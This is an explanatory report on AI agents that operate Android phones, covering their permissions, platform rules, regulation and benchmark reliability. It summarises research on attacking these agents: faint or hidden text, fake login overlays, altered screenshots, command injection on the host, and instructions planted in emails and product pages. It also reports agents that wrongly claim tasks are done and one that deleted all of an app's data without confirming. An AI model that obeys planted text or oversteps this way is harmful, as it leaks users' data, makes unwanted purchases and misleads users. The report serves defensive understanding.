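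To give an agent debugging access, the user switches on debugging and approves the computer that runs the agent. Android then doesn't require separate approval for each app or task. The access lasts until the user switches debugging off or withdraws the approval, so an agent set up to reorder groceries may still have access months after the user stops using it.

### Seven attacks on five agents

Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *(A)I Sees What You Don't*, tested five open-source agents that control a phone over the debugging connection: AppAgent, AppAgentX, Mobile-Agent-v3, Open-AutoGLM and MobA. The researchers assumed that the phone's owner had installed a malicious app that runs in the background while the agent works but can't modify Android or the agent.

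Researchers found weak points in how the agent observes the screen and how it acts. The agent assumes a screenshot shows what the user sees, but a screenshot can contain things that people can't see. To act, the agent sends text and commands through channels that Android's designers built for debugging or accessibility, and other apps can sometimes read or interfere with what it sends.

The researchers ran each attack 20 times against each agent, using the model the agent's developers recommend, or a substitute where that model was unavailable.

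| What the malicious app does | Access it needs | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Shows text too faint for people to notice | Drawing over other apps | Six models read the text in 18 to 20 of 20 trials |
| Puts text where the phone's rounded corners hide it | Drawing over other apps | All five agents read it |
| Covers a real login page with a fake one | Accessibility service | All five agents entered the login details, in every trial |
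| Alters a screenshot before the agent receives it | Shared storage | Worked in 19 or 20 of 20 trials against four agents, but not against MobA |
| Intercepts text that the agent is sending to an app | None | Worked in every trial against three agents, but not against AppAgent or AppAgentX |
| Reads text as the agent enters it | Accessibility service | Worked in every trial against all five agents |
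| Gets the agent to run a command on the computer | Depends on how the attacker delivers the text | Worked in every trial against four agents, but not against Open-AutoGLM |

These rates measure different things. In the test with faint text, the hidden text was a harmless sentence, and a trial succeeded if the model could read it. The rates of 18 to 20 therefore don't measure how often a model would obey a hidden instruction. In the test with the fake login page, the agents did what an attacker would want. The researchers didn't try the fake page on people, who also fall for such pages, but they point out that Android gives these agents no reliable sign that a dialog is genuine.

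Reading text through an accessibility service is an old technique. heise online's *Android 17* mentions Anatsa, a banking trojan that uses the same interface to steal people's login details. An agent gives such malware another opportunity to steal them, but malware with this access endangers the phone's owner even without an agent.

The attack on the computer is more specific to agents. In a demonstration, a user asks AppAgent to send a WeChat message to Alice. The malicious app uses hidden text and an altered screenshot to change what the agent types, and the agent's program then runs part of that text as a command on the computer. The researchers' command only wrote a small file, but an attacker could have installed software the same way. The malicious app needed two permissions, one for drawing over other apps and one for shared storage. Android's sandbox normally confines such an app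 to the phone, but the agent passed the app's text to the computer.

Zhang and colleagues call the weaknesses fundamental design flaws rather than coding mistakes. That seems right for hidden text and fake pages, which affected every agent. It's less convincing for the three attacks that some agents resisted, because those agents relied on programming choices that other developers could copy. MobA sends screenshots to the computer without first saving them on the phone. AppAgent and AppAgentX send typed text directly over the debugging connection, where other apps can't receive it. Open-AutoGLM encodes the text so that the computer can't run it as a command.

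The researchers suggest increasing the contrast of each screenshot before the model processes it, which would help only partly against faint text. To guard against fake pages, an agent can check which app is in front before and after every action and keep a list of the apps it expects to use. Confirmations help less here because they usually depend on the model identifying an action as sensitive, and the attacker controls part of the model's input. If the altered screenshot makes a payment screen look like a routine settings page, no confirmation appears. The researchers therefore want fixed rules to trigger confirmations based on what the action does.

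The researchers also had trouble reporting the security problems they found. They contacted companies including Tencent and Alibaba, but open-source research projects didn't fit neatly into the companies' reporting programmes, and the projects' own pages offered no confidential channel. They sent reports through public contacts and outside reporting services, with a 90-day deadline where feasible. They list no fixes so far and warn that some projects may never respond.

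Most of the attacks require the owner to install a malicious app, so people who use only well-vetted app stores face less risk. The researchers describe one possible exception, in which an attacker hides instructions in the colours of an ordinary-looking picture and sends it by chat. The models they tested could extract such hidden content, but the demonstration on AppAgent used a malicious app.

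They didn't test preinstalled agents. Computer Control should avoid some of these problems because it sends no commands through a computer and takes its screenshots from a separate virtual display, where text drawn over the phone's main screen presumably doesn't appear. A picture with hidden instructions inside an approved app would still reach the model.

### Google Play's rule against autonomous agents

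Google bars agents like PokeClaw from its app store. Google's *Use of the AccessibilityService API* prohibits apps from using the interface to "autonomously initiate, plan, and execute actions or decisions". An app may still follow a fixed script written by a person, such as one that opens the music app when the user plugs in headphones, but it may not use a model to work out the steps of a grocery order.

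The current wording took effect on 28 January 2026. Google's *Preview* of the change explains that autonomous apps can alter settings without permission, get around Android's privacy controls and act without the user's knowledge. Apps that use the interface for permitted purposes must explain in the app what data they collect and get the user's active consent, separately from any other notice.

Google exempts tools whose main purpose is to help people with disabilities. A general voice assistant doesn't qualify, even if it helps some users with motor impairments. The rule stops developers from claiming the exemption for every assistant, but someone who can't easily use a touchscreen might find an excluded assistant more useful than a specialized tool.

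The rule covers only apps in Google's store, so a user can still install an agent from elsewhere and turn on its service. Enforcement has also been patchy. According to heise online, Google threatened in 2017 to remove apps that misused the interface but apparently hasn't followed through.

### Advanced Protection Mode

Android 17 lets users block apps from using accessibility services unless the apps are declared accessibility tools. The second Android 17 beta, in March 2026, added this block to Advanced Protection Mode, a single switch introduced with Android 16 that turns on stronger defences against attacks and harmful apps. When the mode is on, Android also removes accessibility access from any other app that already has it, according to Android Authority's *Android 17 Beta 2 starts clamping down on apps*.

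The block takes an important tool away from trojans such as Anatsa, because they can't read a banking app's screen through an accessibility service that the user can't turn on. Screen readers and switch controls for people with motor impairments still work.

Other useful apps lose access to Android's accessibility interface. When Android Authority tested the beta on a Pixel 9a, it couldn't give dynamicSpot, an app that shows notifications in a floating pop-up, the access it needs. heise online lists the automation tool Tasker and some launchers, which replace the phone's home screen, among the apps that rely on the interface. Password managers such as Bitwarden use it to find the fields in a login form. Google excludes password managers and assistants from its definition of accessibility tools, so Bitwarden would lose this method and PokeClaw would presumably stop working.

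The user can't exempt a trusted app from the block. The message that reports the block offers to switch off Advanced Protection Mode, so a journalist who turned the mode on because of spyware would have to give up its other defences too in order to use one agent. The new block doesn't protect most people, because they never turn the mode on.

### One-time codes arrive three hours late

Android has also made it harder for apps to steal the codes that banks and shops send by text message. An app with permission to read texts now has to wait three hours before it can see a one-time code, according to Privacy Guides' *Android Introduces New Privacy and Security Protections*. These codes usually expire within minutes, so most no longer work by the time a malicious app can read them.

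The delay also affects legitimate apps that read a code to save the user from typing it, or that forward texts to a computer. Many of them can instead use the SMS Retriever API, which lets an app receive a code meant for it without permission to read other messages. An independent agent can't use this API to collect a code that a shop sends for the shop's own login page. The agent has to ask the user for the code, which is inconvenient but keeps a person involved.

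The delay applies to the permission to read texts, but not to text shown on the screen. The phone's messaging app is presumably exempt, because otherwise nobody could use a code in time. An agent with an accessibility service can read the code there as soon as the message is open. Google Play forbids apps from using such workarounds to get text-message data, but this rule for developers doesn't technically stop an agent. Advanced Protection Mode blocks the accessibility workaround for users who turn it on, but an agent on a connected computer could still take a screenshot of the message.

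### ARTEMIS

In September 2026, Google released ARTEMIS, open-source software that lets outside agents operate a phone, mainly to test apps. Legouge (2026), in *Ce projet de Google transforme votre smartphone Android en terrain de jeu*, describes how Claude, Codex or OpenClaw can control a real phone by connecting to ARTEMIS through the Model Context Protocol. For example, a programmer might ask Claude Code to install a new version of an app, open the login page and check for unexpected pop-ups. ARTEMIS would carry out the steps on the phone and return screenshots.

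ARTEMIS doesn't use Computer Control. According to Google's project page, *artemis*, it needs a phone with USB debugging switched on, or a simulated phone. On the first task, it also installs an accessibility service that reads the screen layout. Google says this service communicates only within the phone. The owner sees a notification while the service is running and can remove the service at any time. ARTEMIS can then read the screen with one of Android's testing tools instead.

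Screenshots may still leave the phone and go to whichever company runs the model chosen for ARTEMIS. It can work with models from Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and others, according to IlSoftware.it's *Google ARTEMIS open source*.

ARTEMIS has two modes, Flash and Pro. In Flash, one model looks at the screen and acts, taking about 3 to 5 seconds per step. According to Google, Flash doesn't make a plan, check actions before carrying them out, or verify the result at the end. It also has no step limit by default. Pro takes 15 to 40 seconds per step. It writes a plan, checks that the intended button is still in place before an individual tap, and compares the outcome with the original request. A 30-step task would take roughly two minutes in Flash and 7 to 20 minutes in Pro.

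The check before each tap catches misplaced taps, such as when a banner slides into place while the model is processing, but it would allow a tap on the correct "buy" button. Pro also skips the check when it sends several taps in quick succession, which it does for controls that vanish after a moment.

Google reports that ARTEMIS completes more than 99% of the tasks in AndroidWorld. Clubic's *Cette IA de Google utilise votre smartphone Android à votre place* says AndroidWorld has 116 tasks in 20 apps and cautions that the score doesn't mean every real test will succeed. AndroidWorld measures whether an agent finishes ordinary tasks, not whether it resists an attacker, so the score has no bearing on the weaknesses Zhang and colleagues found.

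Supervision is better in some ways than on a phone alone, because the user can watch a live copy of the phone's screen on the computer and replay the session afterwards. But ARTEMIS can also run tasks in the background and send a notification when they finish, so nobody has to be watching. Running unwatched matters little on a test phone with an invented account, but on a personal phone the agent would have access to the owner's messages and logged-in apps.

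### Who should get the safer permission?

The case for reserving Computer Control for preinstalled assistants is strong. Criminals have abused accessibility services for years, and people often approve requests they don't understand. If any app could ask to operate other apps in the background, a user could give a fake assistant that access with one careless tap. Because few assistants are preinstalled, Google and the manufacturers know who built each one and can hold that company responsible.

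But the restriction also gives Google and the phone makers an advantage over other agent developers. A user who prefers Claude can't give it the access that Gemini has, however much they trust Anthropic. An agent can avoid the restriction by working without the phone, as Claude Duet does. According to Grush, Duet asks for confirmation before sending messages or signing documents. But it needs the services it visits to cooperate. Walmart has built a gateway for agents, while Amazon doesn't want them.

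Developers whose agents run on the phone have to request far broader access than they need. An independent grocery agent needs one shopping app for ten minutes, but Android's accessibility setting gives it access to every app indefinitely. Unknown developers therefore request much broader access than the companies Google trusts most have. This is bad for security as well as competition, because users get used to approving the kind of access that malware exploits.

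On 16 July, the European Commission (2026) required Google to give rival AI services equal access to Android features under the Digital Markets Act. The Hacker News reports that rivals must be able to use screen automation by 1 August 2027, but that Google may require them to be certified first. Outside bodies will certify assistants for free. Google approves these bodies and can withdraw its approval, but it can't revoke an assistant's certificate.

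Google objects that the requirements "risk undermining vital privacy and security guardrails for millions of Europeans", according to MacRumors' *EU Orders Google to Give Rival AI Apps the Same Android Access* (2026). *Rival AI assistants could soon gain full access to Android features* (Siddiqui, 2026) reports a similar warning about giving outside apps deep system access. On screen automation, Google overlooks the access that outside apps can already get. A certified assistant confined to a few named apps would be safer than the same assistant with an accessibility service, if Google keeps those limits when it opens Computer Control to others.

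Wolters Kluwer's *Keeping the Gate* (2026) makes the opposite criticism, that the order leaves Google too much control. For example, an assistant must be "adequately hardened against key agentic risks", which no simple test can establish. Google may also temporarily suspend a certified assistant if it has consistent evidence of practices that could seriously harm users, and Google judges that evidence itself. The vague standard is partly unavoidable, since nobody knows how to make an agent immune to planted text, but it makes it easier for Google to delay assistants that compete with its own.

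Small projects may also be unable to get certified. The criteria include procedures for monitoring an assistant's resilience and keeping up with new vulnerabilities, which a company like Anthropic can document more easily than the volunteers behind an open-source app can. Without help qualifying, projects like PokeClaw will probably keep using accessibility services.

Google's objection is stronger against another part of the order, which will let any app ask for continuous background access to the screen's contents, the microphone and the camera. Apps won't need certification for this, and users will see the same light consent prompts that Google's own AI services use. An app with this access couldn't tap anything, but it could read a bank balance or a one-time code as soon as it appeared. Google can ask the Commission to require certification for this access too, if it shows good cause.

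## Experiments with hostile instructions on the agent's screen

Most of the attacks that Zhang and colleagues tried need a malicious app on the phone. An attacker can also put instructions in text that an agent may read, such as a product description, an email or a calendar invitation. Three experiments measured how often this works. *Hijacking JARVIS* (July 2025) tested text that any seller or member of a social network could post. In *Not an A11y*, Deivasigamani, Alvi and colleagues (2026) planted instructions in content that agents read through the accessibility tree, some of it invisible to the user. In *Mobile Probe*, Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026) first watched each agent do a task, then tailored the attack to the steps it took.

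Two of the experiments ran on emulators, which are phones simulated on a computer. The set-ups also differ in other ways, so the rates aren't directly comparable.

| | Posted text (July 2025) | Accessibility tree (August 2026) | Fitted attacks (November 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the attacker can do | Publish text in an app, but not change the app or Android | Influence notifications, web pages, notes, contacts and hidden labels | Publish text, or distribute an altered copy of an app |
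| Agents | Seven research agents | MobileRun and Mobile-Use | Two models working alone, and one pair of models |
| Main models | GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, DeepSeek-R1 | Gemma 4 31B, Qwen3.6 35B | Gemini 3.1 Pro, GUI-Owl 1.5 8B |
| Test | 58 tasks on an emulator, plus 840 single steps on screenshots | 420 trials on Samsung phones | 83 attacks on emulators |
| An attack succeeds if | The agent takes the step that the text suggests | The agent looks up a number in the phone's settings and reports it | The agent does everything the attacker wanted |
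| Defence tested | Extra training | None | None |

### What reaches an agent on a phone

An attacker can often send hostile instructions directly to a phone, because anyone with the user's number or email address can put a message on the device. Instructions planted on a web page reach an agent only if it visits that page. *MobileWorldSafety* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes taking in unverified emails, posts and messages as a core function of mobile devices. An agent that opens the inbox to answer one email may see several others, and a message that arrives during a task can appear in the next screenshot.

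Notifications also arrive unasked, but there is less experimental evidence about them than about messages. *GhostEI-Bench* (2025) cites an earlier demonstration of attacks through malicious notifications. Jin and colleagues left notifications out because the banners have little room for text and disappear so quickly that an agent that looks at the screen every few seconds may never see one. Deivasigamani and colleagues did plant text in a notification, but the user in their test had asked the agent to check the notifications, so it was already looking for them.

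Inside an app, text written by a stranger appears beside the app's own text and can imitate it, for example by looking like an Android warning or a checkout step.

On the web, an attacker may be able to hide instructions in a page's code. Android's sandbox stops outsiders from inserting invisible elements into another company's app, so they have to use the places where the app lets them write. But the accessibility tree can contain labels that never appear on the screen, such as a description of a photograph for a blind user. Someone watching every step the agent takes on the screen would miss an instruction in such a label.

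### Text that any seller could post

For *Hijacking JARVIS*, researchers from two Chinese universities and the phone maker Xiaomi simulated hostile posts without publishing any. They installed an app on the emulator to detect when a particular screen opened and draw their text over a genuine title or description. The app also changed the accessibility tree to match, so the agent got the same text from the screen and the tree. The researchers placed text only where an outsider could legitimately write.

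The texts came in three strengths. The weakest simply told the agent to click. The middle kind tied the click to the user's task, for instance by claiming that it would enable the delete function. People wrote the strongest by hand to suit the app or look like system notices. On average, the agents took the suggested step in 9.8% of trials with the weakest texts, 24.8% with the middle kind and 28.8% with the strongest. Attackers can therefore use a program to produce the middle kind from a template and succeed almost as often as with handwritten messages.

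The messages succeeded most often at making agents stop. Handwritten messages with false claims that the task was finished or impossible ended it in 43.1% of trials, while requests for a click led to one in 34.9%. A thief gains nothing by stopping an agent, but the user could be left believing that the agent has paid a bill when it hasn't.

Aria UI, an agent running on GPT-4o, did more damage than it would have by following the planted message. A user wanted to delete a single recipe from a recipe app, and the message said that the task was infeasible. The agent concluded that the app was broken. Without asking for confirmation, it opened Android's settings and cleared the app's data, which deleted every recipe.

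Screenshots made the agents better at their tasks but also easier to mislead. In the single-step tests, GPT-4o followed the planted text in 29.2% of cases when it had only a text listing of the screen, and in 44.2% when it also had a screenshot. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had the lowest rates, at 16.3% and 23.2%. The researchers suspect that models accept content in a screenshot more readily than content in a text listing.

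A program that scans the screen for hostile text reliably caught only crude attacks. A detector based on GPT-4o mini flagged 98.3% of screens with a hostile pop-up, but only 37.9% of those where hostile text replaced part of the app's normal content. It also flagged about one in ten clean screens, which would mean several false alarms in a long task.

The researchers tried extra training as a defence on a small open model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B. Training it on ordinary screenshots raised its accuracy on clean screens from 32.3% to 49.5%, but also raised the rate at which it followed planted text from 27.9% to 46.4%. When the training examples included planted text together with the correct action, the model followed planted text at a rate of 33.0%, which removed most of that increase but was still above the original 27.9%. The test attacks were of the same kind as those in the training examples,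 and a new kind might work better.

All these rates are now out of date. Even with no hostile text on the screen, the 2025 agents completed about 26% of the tasks on average, and the best combination completed 48.3%, so few people would have trusted them with an errand.

### Labels that the user can't see

Deivasigamani and colleagues at Radboud University in the Netherlands ran their tests on physical Samsung phones connected to a computer through Android's debugging tools. Both agents they tested rely mainly on the accessibility tree. Mobile-Use also gets screenshots, and MobileRun can work with or without them.

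In eight of the nine routes tested, the planted text told the agent it had to open the phone's settings, find the build number and include it in its answer. The build number identifies the version of the phone's software and is harmless. The agent reported it only in its answer or its logs, so a success shows that the agent followed the planted instructions but doesn't show that an attacker received any data.

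| Where the agent met the text | MobileRun with Gemma | MobileRun with Qwen | Mobile-Use with Gemma | Mobile-Use with Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notification | 80% | 25% | 80% | 0% |
| Window over the app in use | 75% | 20% | 60% | 0% |
| Window from another app | 50% | 5% | 60% | 0% |
| Hidden label | 95% | 65% | 80% | 40% |
| Web page | 95% | 60% | 100% | 80% |
| Calendar event | 70% | 60% | 60% | 0% |
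| Note | 90% | 90% | 100% | 0% |
| Contact | 85% | 65% | 60% | 0% |
| Guide that the agent consults | 100% | 100% | – | – |
| Average | 82.2% | 54.4% | 75.0% | 15.0% |

The percentages are imprecise because they come from few trials. Each figure for Mobile-Use in the upper rows comes from five trials, so 80% means four out of five. Each figure for MobileRun comes from 20 trials, or 10 for the guide.

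To test hidden labels, the researchers wrote an app that showed the user a harmless text and put the instruction only in the accessibility tree. Screenshots hardly helped, although an agent could in principle use one to notice that the instruction wasn't visible on the screen. MobileRun with Qwen obeyed the hidden text in three of five trials in both of its modes with screenshots. In its two modes without them, it obeyed in three of five and four of five trials.

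This attack needs more access than putting hostile instructions in a product review, because an app's developer normally writes its labels. A dishonest developer could use it, but a stranger could only use it through an app that turns other people's text into labels. One example might be an app that lets users describe their photographs for blind people.

Hostile instructions that interrupted the agent generally worked less well than those in material it had to read. MobileRun was least likely to obey instructions in a Chrome window that appeared while it was summarizing a Telegram message. It was much more likely to obey instructions in a web page's terms and conditions or a contact's notes field. A user can't prevent these attacks by telling the agent to ignore interruptions, because the agent has to read that material to do its task.

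The result for notes is harder to interpret. The user asked for a summary of a grocery list whose last item named the build number. An agent that opened the settings did more than summarize, but it was at least trying to complete the list, which is more excusable than obeying a pop-up about a different task.

MobileRun's guide to a particular app is a short document called an AppCard. The researchers added an unauthorized action to the Gmail AppCard, and both models carried it out every time. To do this, an attacker would have to alter a file the agent already relies on or persuade the user to install a bad one. Mobile-Use has no such guides, so a fair comparison excludes the AppCard results. Without them, MobileRun's averages are 80% with Gemma and about 49% with Qwen.

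Mobile-Use completed the planted goal in 75.0% of trials with Gemma but only 15.0% with Qwen, although nothing else about the agent changed. The 15.0% understates the risk with Qwen, because in 27.5% of trials the agent took at least one step towards the goal, such as opening the settings, whether or not it finished.

Deivasigamani and colleagues propose several defences without testing them. An agent could record which app each piece of text came from and whether the user can see it, and treat none of that text as an instruction unless the user has said so. It could also check with the user before leaving the app that the task involves, for example before opening the settings while working on a grocery list.

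### Attacks fitted to the agent's route

Planted text can only work if the agent reads it. If researchers put it in an email and the agent finds the same information in the calendar, the agent counts as safe even though it never saw the text. Jin and colleagues found that when a security expert chose in advance where to plant the text, Gemini 3.1 Pro missed it in 13.3% of tasks and GUI-Owl, a smaller open model, in 22.9%. GUI-Owl, the less capable agent, left the expected path more often, which made it look safer than it was.

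The researchers first let each agent do the task without an attack and recorded its route. A language model picked the page where the agent was about to make an important decision and wrote several hostile instructions to suit that page. Other models threw out the instructions that looked out of place. The agent then did the task again with one of the remaining instructions on the screen, and a judge graded whether the agent ignored, refused, partly followed or fully followed the instruction. The system used the grade to rewrite the instruction and tried again, up to 15 times per task.

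Attacks built this way succeeded in 85.1% of cases against each of Gemini and GUI-Owl, and in 86.3% against a combination in which Gemini plans and a second model finds the buttons. Most of that success came from rewriting the attack over repeated attempts. Without the rewriting, the rate against Gemini fell to 28.5%.

The overall rates also combine two kinds of attack. In 44 of the 83 cases, the attacker's text was in an email, a message, a post or a product page, and these attacks succeeded 78% to 82% of the time. In the other 39, an altered copy of an app showed a false dialog, and the attack counted as successful if the agent pressed "accept", which it did 89% to 96% of the time. A user gets such a copy by installing an app from outside the official stores, such as an unofficial version without ads.

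In one example, the user asks the agent to confirm a meeting by email. An attacker has planted a passage in the correspondence claiming that the sender has a new phone number and would like a text message too. The agent sends the email, then sends the meeting time to the attacker. In another example, a product description leads the agent to order two sets of temporary tattoos when the user wanted one.

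In both examples the user gets roughly what they asked for. Jin and colleagues measured how often this happens. They used attacks that steal or alter data, and tasks that the agent could complete when not under attack. Gemini still finished the user's task in 68.1% of the successful attacks, and GUI-Owl in 46.4%. Attacks on a better agent may therefore be harder to notice, since it can complete both the user's task and the attacker's.

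*DIBench* supports a similar conclusion with a much larger set of cases, covering more than 36,000 altered screens, four agent frameworks and seven models. The planted texts changed what the agents selected but also raised the share of tasks counted as complete, so a developer who checked only whether the agent finished would have recorded an improvement.

The agents were somewhat better at resisting attacks that openly contradicted the user. Attacks meant to make the task fail succeeded in 75% to 81% of cases, while attacks that added a theft or a change to what the agent was already doing succeeded in 85% to 92%. The model can check a hostile instruction against the user's request, but the request may not rule out an extra action. For example, a request to confirm a meeting by email doesn't rule out sending a text message as well.

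The 85% figure is the share of tasks for which the researchers found a working attack within 15 attempts, not the chance that any given planted message will work. The researchers could watch the agent, read its reasoning and place text on the emulator with full administrator rights, while an attacker who posts a review can do none of these things. When Jin and colleagues had a model write a single text without refining it, the text worked against Gemini in only 7.6% of the cases involving ordinary text.

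But a determined attacker can test and revise hostile text on their own phone, using a publicly available agent. Once the text works, using it requires no special access. The attacker would still have to guess what the victim will ask for, which is difficult for a private errand and easier for a common one, such as ordering a popular product from a big shop.

### Newer models and simple defences

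Jin and colleagues also reused the middle-strength texts from *Hijacking JARVIS*, changing only task-specific details. These succeeded in 10.6% of cases against Gemini 3.1 Pro and 40.9% against GUI-Owl. In 2025, texts of that strength had averaged 24.8%. The figures are only loosely comparable, because the older study counted a single misled step as a success, while the newer one required the attack to achieve its whole aim. Still, crude texts seem to have little effect on a strong recent model and considerable effect on a small model of the kind that might run on the phone itself.

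Texts written for the task at hand are another matter. Chen and colleagues placed instructions in emails, messages, web pages, posts, files and the results of outside tools, with a different instruction for each of 142 tasks in 13 Android apps. They ran the tasks on emulators and didn't adapt the texts to each agent's behaviour. Of the runs in which the agent reached the text, the attack succeeded at least partly in these shares:

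| Model | Attack success |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 66.9% |
| Qwen3.5 397B | 51.6% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 49.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 47.5% |
| GUI-Owl 1.5 32B | 44.3% |
| MAI-UI 8B | 40.4% |

If only fully completed attacks count, Gemini's rate falls to about 58% and Claude's to 33%, still far above the 10.6% for the recycled texts. Part of the gap comes from the different tasks and ways of counting, but the main cause is probably that a text about the email on the agent's screen is more convincing than a general notice.

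The most capable model in the table was also the easiest to hijack. Chen and colleagues think skill at working across apps also makes an agent better at carrying out an attacker's instructions. Longer reasoning didn't help. Gemini 3 Flash fell for 57.9% of the attacks with extended reasoning and 51.2% without it. The rate was higher mainly because, with extended reasoning, the model partly followed instructions in cases where it would otherwise have given up.

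Success also depended on where the instructions appeared. Those in messages and emails worked well against all four general models, perhaps because a message addressed to the user seems to need an answer. Those in the results of outside tools worked least well against every model. This is mildly encouraging for functions that apps offer to assistants, which also return structured results, although Chen and colleagues tested outside servers, not Android's AppFunctions.

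They then tried two defences on the Qwen model. The simpler one was a paragraph in the model's standing instructions telling it to distrust content from the environment. The attack rate fell from 51.6% to 37.0%, but the number of tasks completed safely rose only from 58 to 60, while the number abandoned rose from 2 to 20. Nearly all the attacks that the paragraph prevented ended in abandoned tasks. This is still a gain for the user, since an unsent email is better than one sent to a thief, but the paragraph rarely got the agent to ignore the hostile text and finish the task.

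The second defence added a scanner for hostile text and a check before each risky action, for instance that the user had authorized the recipient. This broadly resembles Chrome's layered checks. The added defence lowered the attack rate only slightly further, to 35.7%, and the agent abandoned 24 tasks. The scanner caught texts that openly told the agent to ignore its instructions, but many of the planted texts looked like ordinary parts of the email or order.

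None of these models is the newest. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro date from autumn 2025, and Google's guides for building phone agents now use Gemini 3.7 Flash. Research tends to lag behind products, and in September 2026 *When Agents See Differently* (2026) still included GPT-4o in its tests. The high rates on models from 2025 and 2026 make it unlikely that newer ones are immune, but they don't establish whether the current rate is 50% or 5%.

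### From the laboratory to a phone in use

The use of emulators is probably the least serious limitation, because Deivasigamani and colleagues also got high attack success rates on real phones. But their phones contained content made for the test and were tidier than most people's. A real inbox full of newsletters might distract an agent from a planted message, or give an attacker more places to hide one.

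A bigger gap is that none of the three studies tested screen automation, Chrome's auto browse or the Doubao phone, so they didn't test the limits that Google and ByteDance have put around their models in these products. Jin and colleagues, for example, attacked Gemini 3.1 Pro through a research program, not through the Gemini app on a Pixel.

Some of the attacks would probably fail against those limits even if the model followed the hostile instructions. Computer Control doesn't let the assistant launch an app that the session doesn't name. This would keep the agent out of Android's settings, where the build number is, and would stop an agent working only in an email app from opening the messaging app to send a stranger the time of a meeting. It wouldn't stop the agent from buying a second set of tattoos, because the agent never leaves the shopping app. Only the final confirmation could stop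 that purchase. Jin and colleagues' attacks succeeded in 76% to 82% of the tasks that involved a single app.

Agents without such limits have to rely on the model. MobileRun 0.6.0 and Mobile-Use 3.3.0 are published software, so their results show flaws in agents that people can already use. Before publication, Jin and colleagues shared their findings with the developers of the agents they attacked, and they haven't released the attack texts that worked.

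In all three studies, the researchers staged their own attacks against invented accounts and content, and none describes a criminal using such an attack on a real person's phone. The reported rates measure how often an agent follows hostile text once it has read it. Laboratory tests can't measure how often agents encounter such text in daily use, because that depends on how many attackers think phone agents are worth the trouble.

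## Ordinary mistakes and what a user can catch on a phone

An agent can get an errand wrong even when nobody is attacking it. On its help page for screen automation, Google warns that Gemini may tap the wrong button, put the wrong quantity in the cart or forget an item. Gemini may also report that a task is done when it isn't, or ask the user to take over a step that it could have done itself. These mistakes can happen on any errand, so for most users they probably matter more often than hostile text does.

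### How AndroidWorld tests an agent

Many of the success rates that developers quote for phone agents come from *AndroidWorld* (Rawles, Clinckemaillie and colleagues, 2024), which tests agents on everyday tasks such as adding a calendar event, starting a note or sending a text message. A program fills in the names, dates and numbers at random, so an agent can't succeed by memorizing the answers.

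One task, for example, is to text a given message to a given number. The program prepares the phone and lets the agent work. When the agent stops, the program searches the phone's message database for a message with that text and number. An agent that claims to have sent the message but hasn't gets no credit. Some tasks have two parts, such as writing a note and then texting its contents to somebody, and an agent that completes only one part gets half the credit.

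Every run uses a simulated Pixel 6 with Android 13, with the clock set to the same minute in October 2023. This makes results repeatable but also makes the test easier than real life in some ways. Rawles and colleagues chose apps that need no login and keep their data on the phone, which excludes taxis, food delivery and online groceries. *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2026), a critique of such tests, points out that AndroidWorld varies the details of a task but doesn't systematically vary the look of the apps or the data already in them. The check for a text message also looks only for the message the user wanted, so an agent that sent it to a second person as well would apparently pass.

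### From 30.6% to a claimed 99%

In 2024, the best agent that Rawles and colleagues tested completed 30.6% of the tasks, and people completed 80.0%. Agents have improved a great deal since then:

| Who did the tasks | Date | Success on AndroidWorld | Who reported the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| M3A, an early agent | 2024 | 30.6% | Rawles and colleagues, who built it |
| People | 2024 | 80.0% | Rawles and colleagues |
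| GUI-Owl 1.5 32B | June 2026 | 69.3% | Gu and colleagues |
| Claude Code with Opus 4.7, typing commands | June 2026 | 71.8% | Gu and colleagues |
| Holo4-27B | September 2026 | 85.1% | H Company, its developer |
| ARTEMIS | September 2026 | Over 99% | Google, its developer |

The Holo4 figure is the highest of the nine that LLM Reference, a site that tracks benchmark results, listed in November. H Company averaged it over two to four runs and reported a cost of $0.08 per task. The two highest scores in the table come from developers testing their own agents, with their own software around the model, while the lower figures for 2026 come from researchers who ran other developers' models. The gap may partly reflect better agents and partly more favourable test conditions, but the scores alone don't show how much each contributes.

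AndroidWorld is also becoming too easy to be useful for ranking the best agents. On the harder MobileWorld, where most tasks involve several apps, Claude Code with Opus 4.7 scored 51.9% in June. A month later, the *Qwen-UI-Agent Technical Report* (2026) reported that its 27-billion-parameter model scored 82.1% on the part of MobileWorld that an agent can complete using only the screen. The agent had up to 50 steps per task. Doubling that limit raised the score only to 85.5%, so most of the remaining failures weren't caused by running out of steps.

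Qwen's developers also tested the agent on physical phones. One test, *AndroidDaily* (2026), covers commercial apps whose code isn't public, so it is closer to the errands people hand over. The agent's 85.5% score on MobileWorld means it fails about one task in seven, which is too often to call it reliable for an errand like ordering groceries. The developers nonetheless conclude that it handles long tasks across commercial apps reliably.

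### Why long errands fail

If an agent gets each step right 99% of the time, and any wrong step ruins the errand, it would finish a 30-step errand about 74% of the time (0.99^30). A user who gave the agent one such errand a day would see about eight failures a month. To finish 95% of these errands, the agent would have to get 99.83% of its steps right, or make about one error in 585 steps.

The same arithmetic helps explain why agents score lower on benchmarks with longer tasks. An agent that finishes 70% of 14-step tasks gets about 97.5% of its steps right. At that rate, it would finish about half of 28-step tasks. Gu and colleagues found average lengths close to these for AndroidWorld and MobileWorld, where Opus 4.7 scores 71.8% and 51.9%. The match is partly coincidence, because an agent that types commands needs a different number of steps, and MobileWorld's tasks are harder as well as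 longer.

The calculation is too pessimistic in one way, because agents can recover when something goes wrong, as Gemini did when Zomato opened on an unexpected screen. If an agent fixes half of its wrong steps, its effective success rate rises to 99.5% per step, and it finishes 86% of 30-step errands.

Errors also aren't independent. An agent that misreads "oat milk" as "oat milk yoghurt" at the start may carry out all 30 steps perfectly and still order the wrong item. Checking for misplaced taps won't catch this error, but showing the user a plan before the agent begins might.

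### Nine minutes for dinner

Reviewers who tried screen automation on their own phones found it slow. Johnson (2026) tested it on a Pixel 10 Pro and a Galaxy S26 Ultra for her Verge article, *Gemini task automation is slow, clunky, and super impressive*. Gemini took nine minutes to order her dinner, but she wrote that it still felt like the future.

In 9to5Google's *Gemini can now order your lunch as Android app control rolls out*, a tester asked for a spicy chicken sandwich from Popeyes on Uber Eats, and Gemini took over the app as expected. Siddiqui's order in November also went smoothly, apart from a free dessert he hadn't requested.

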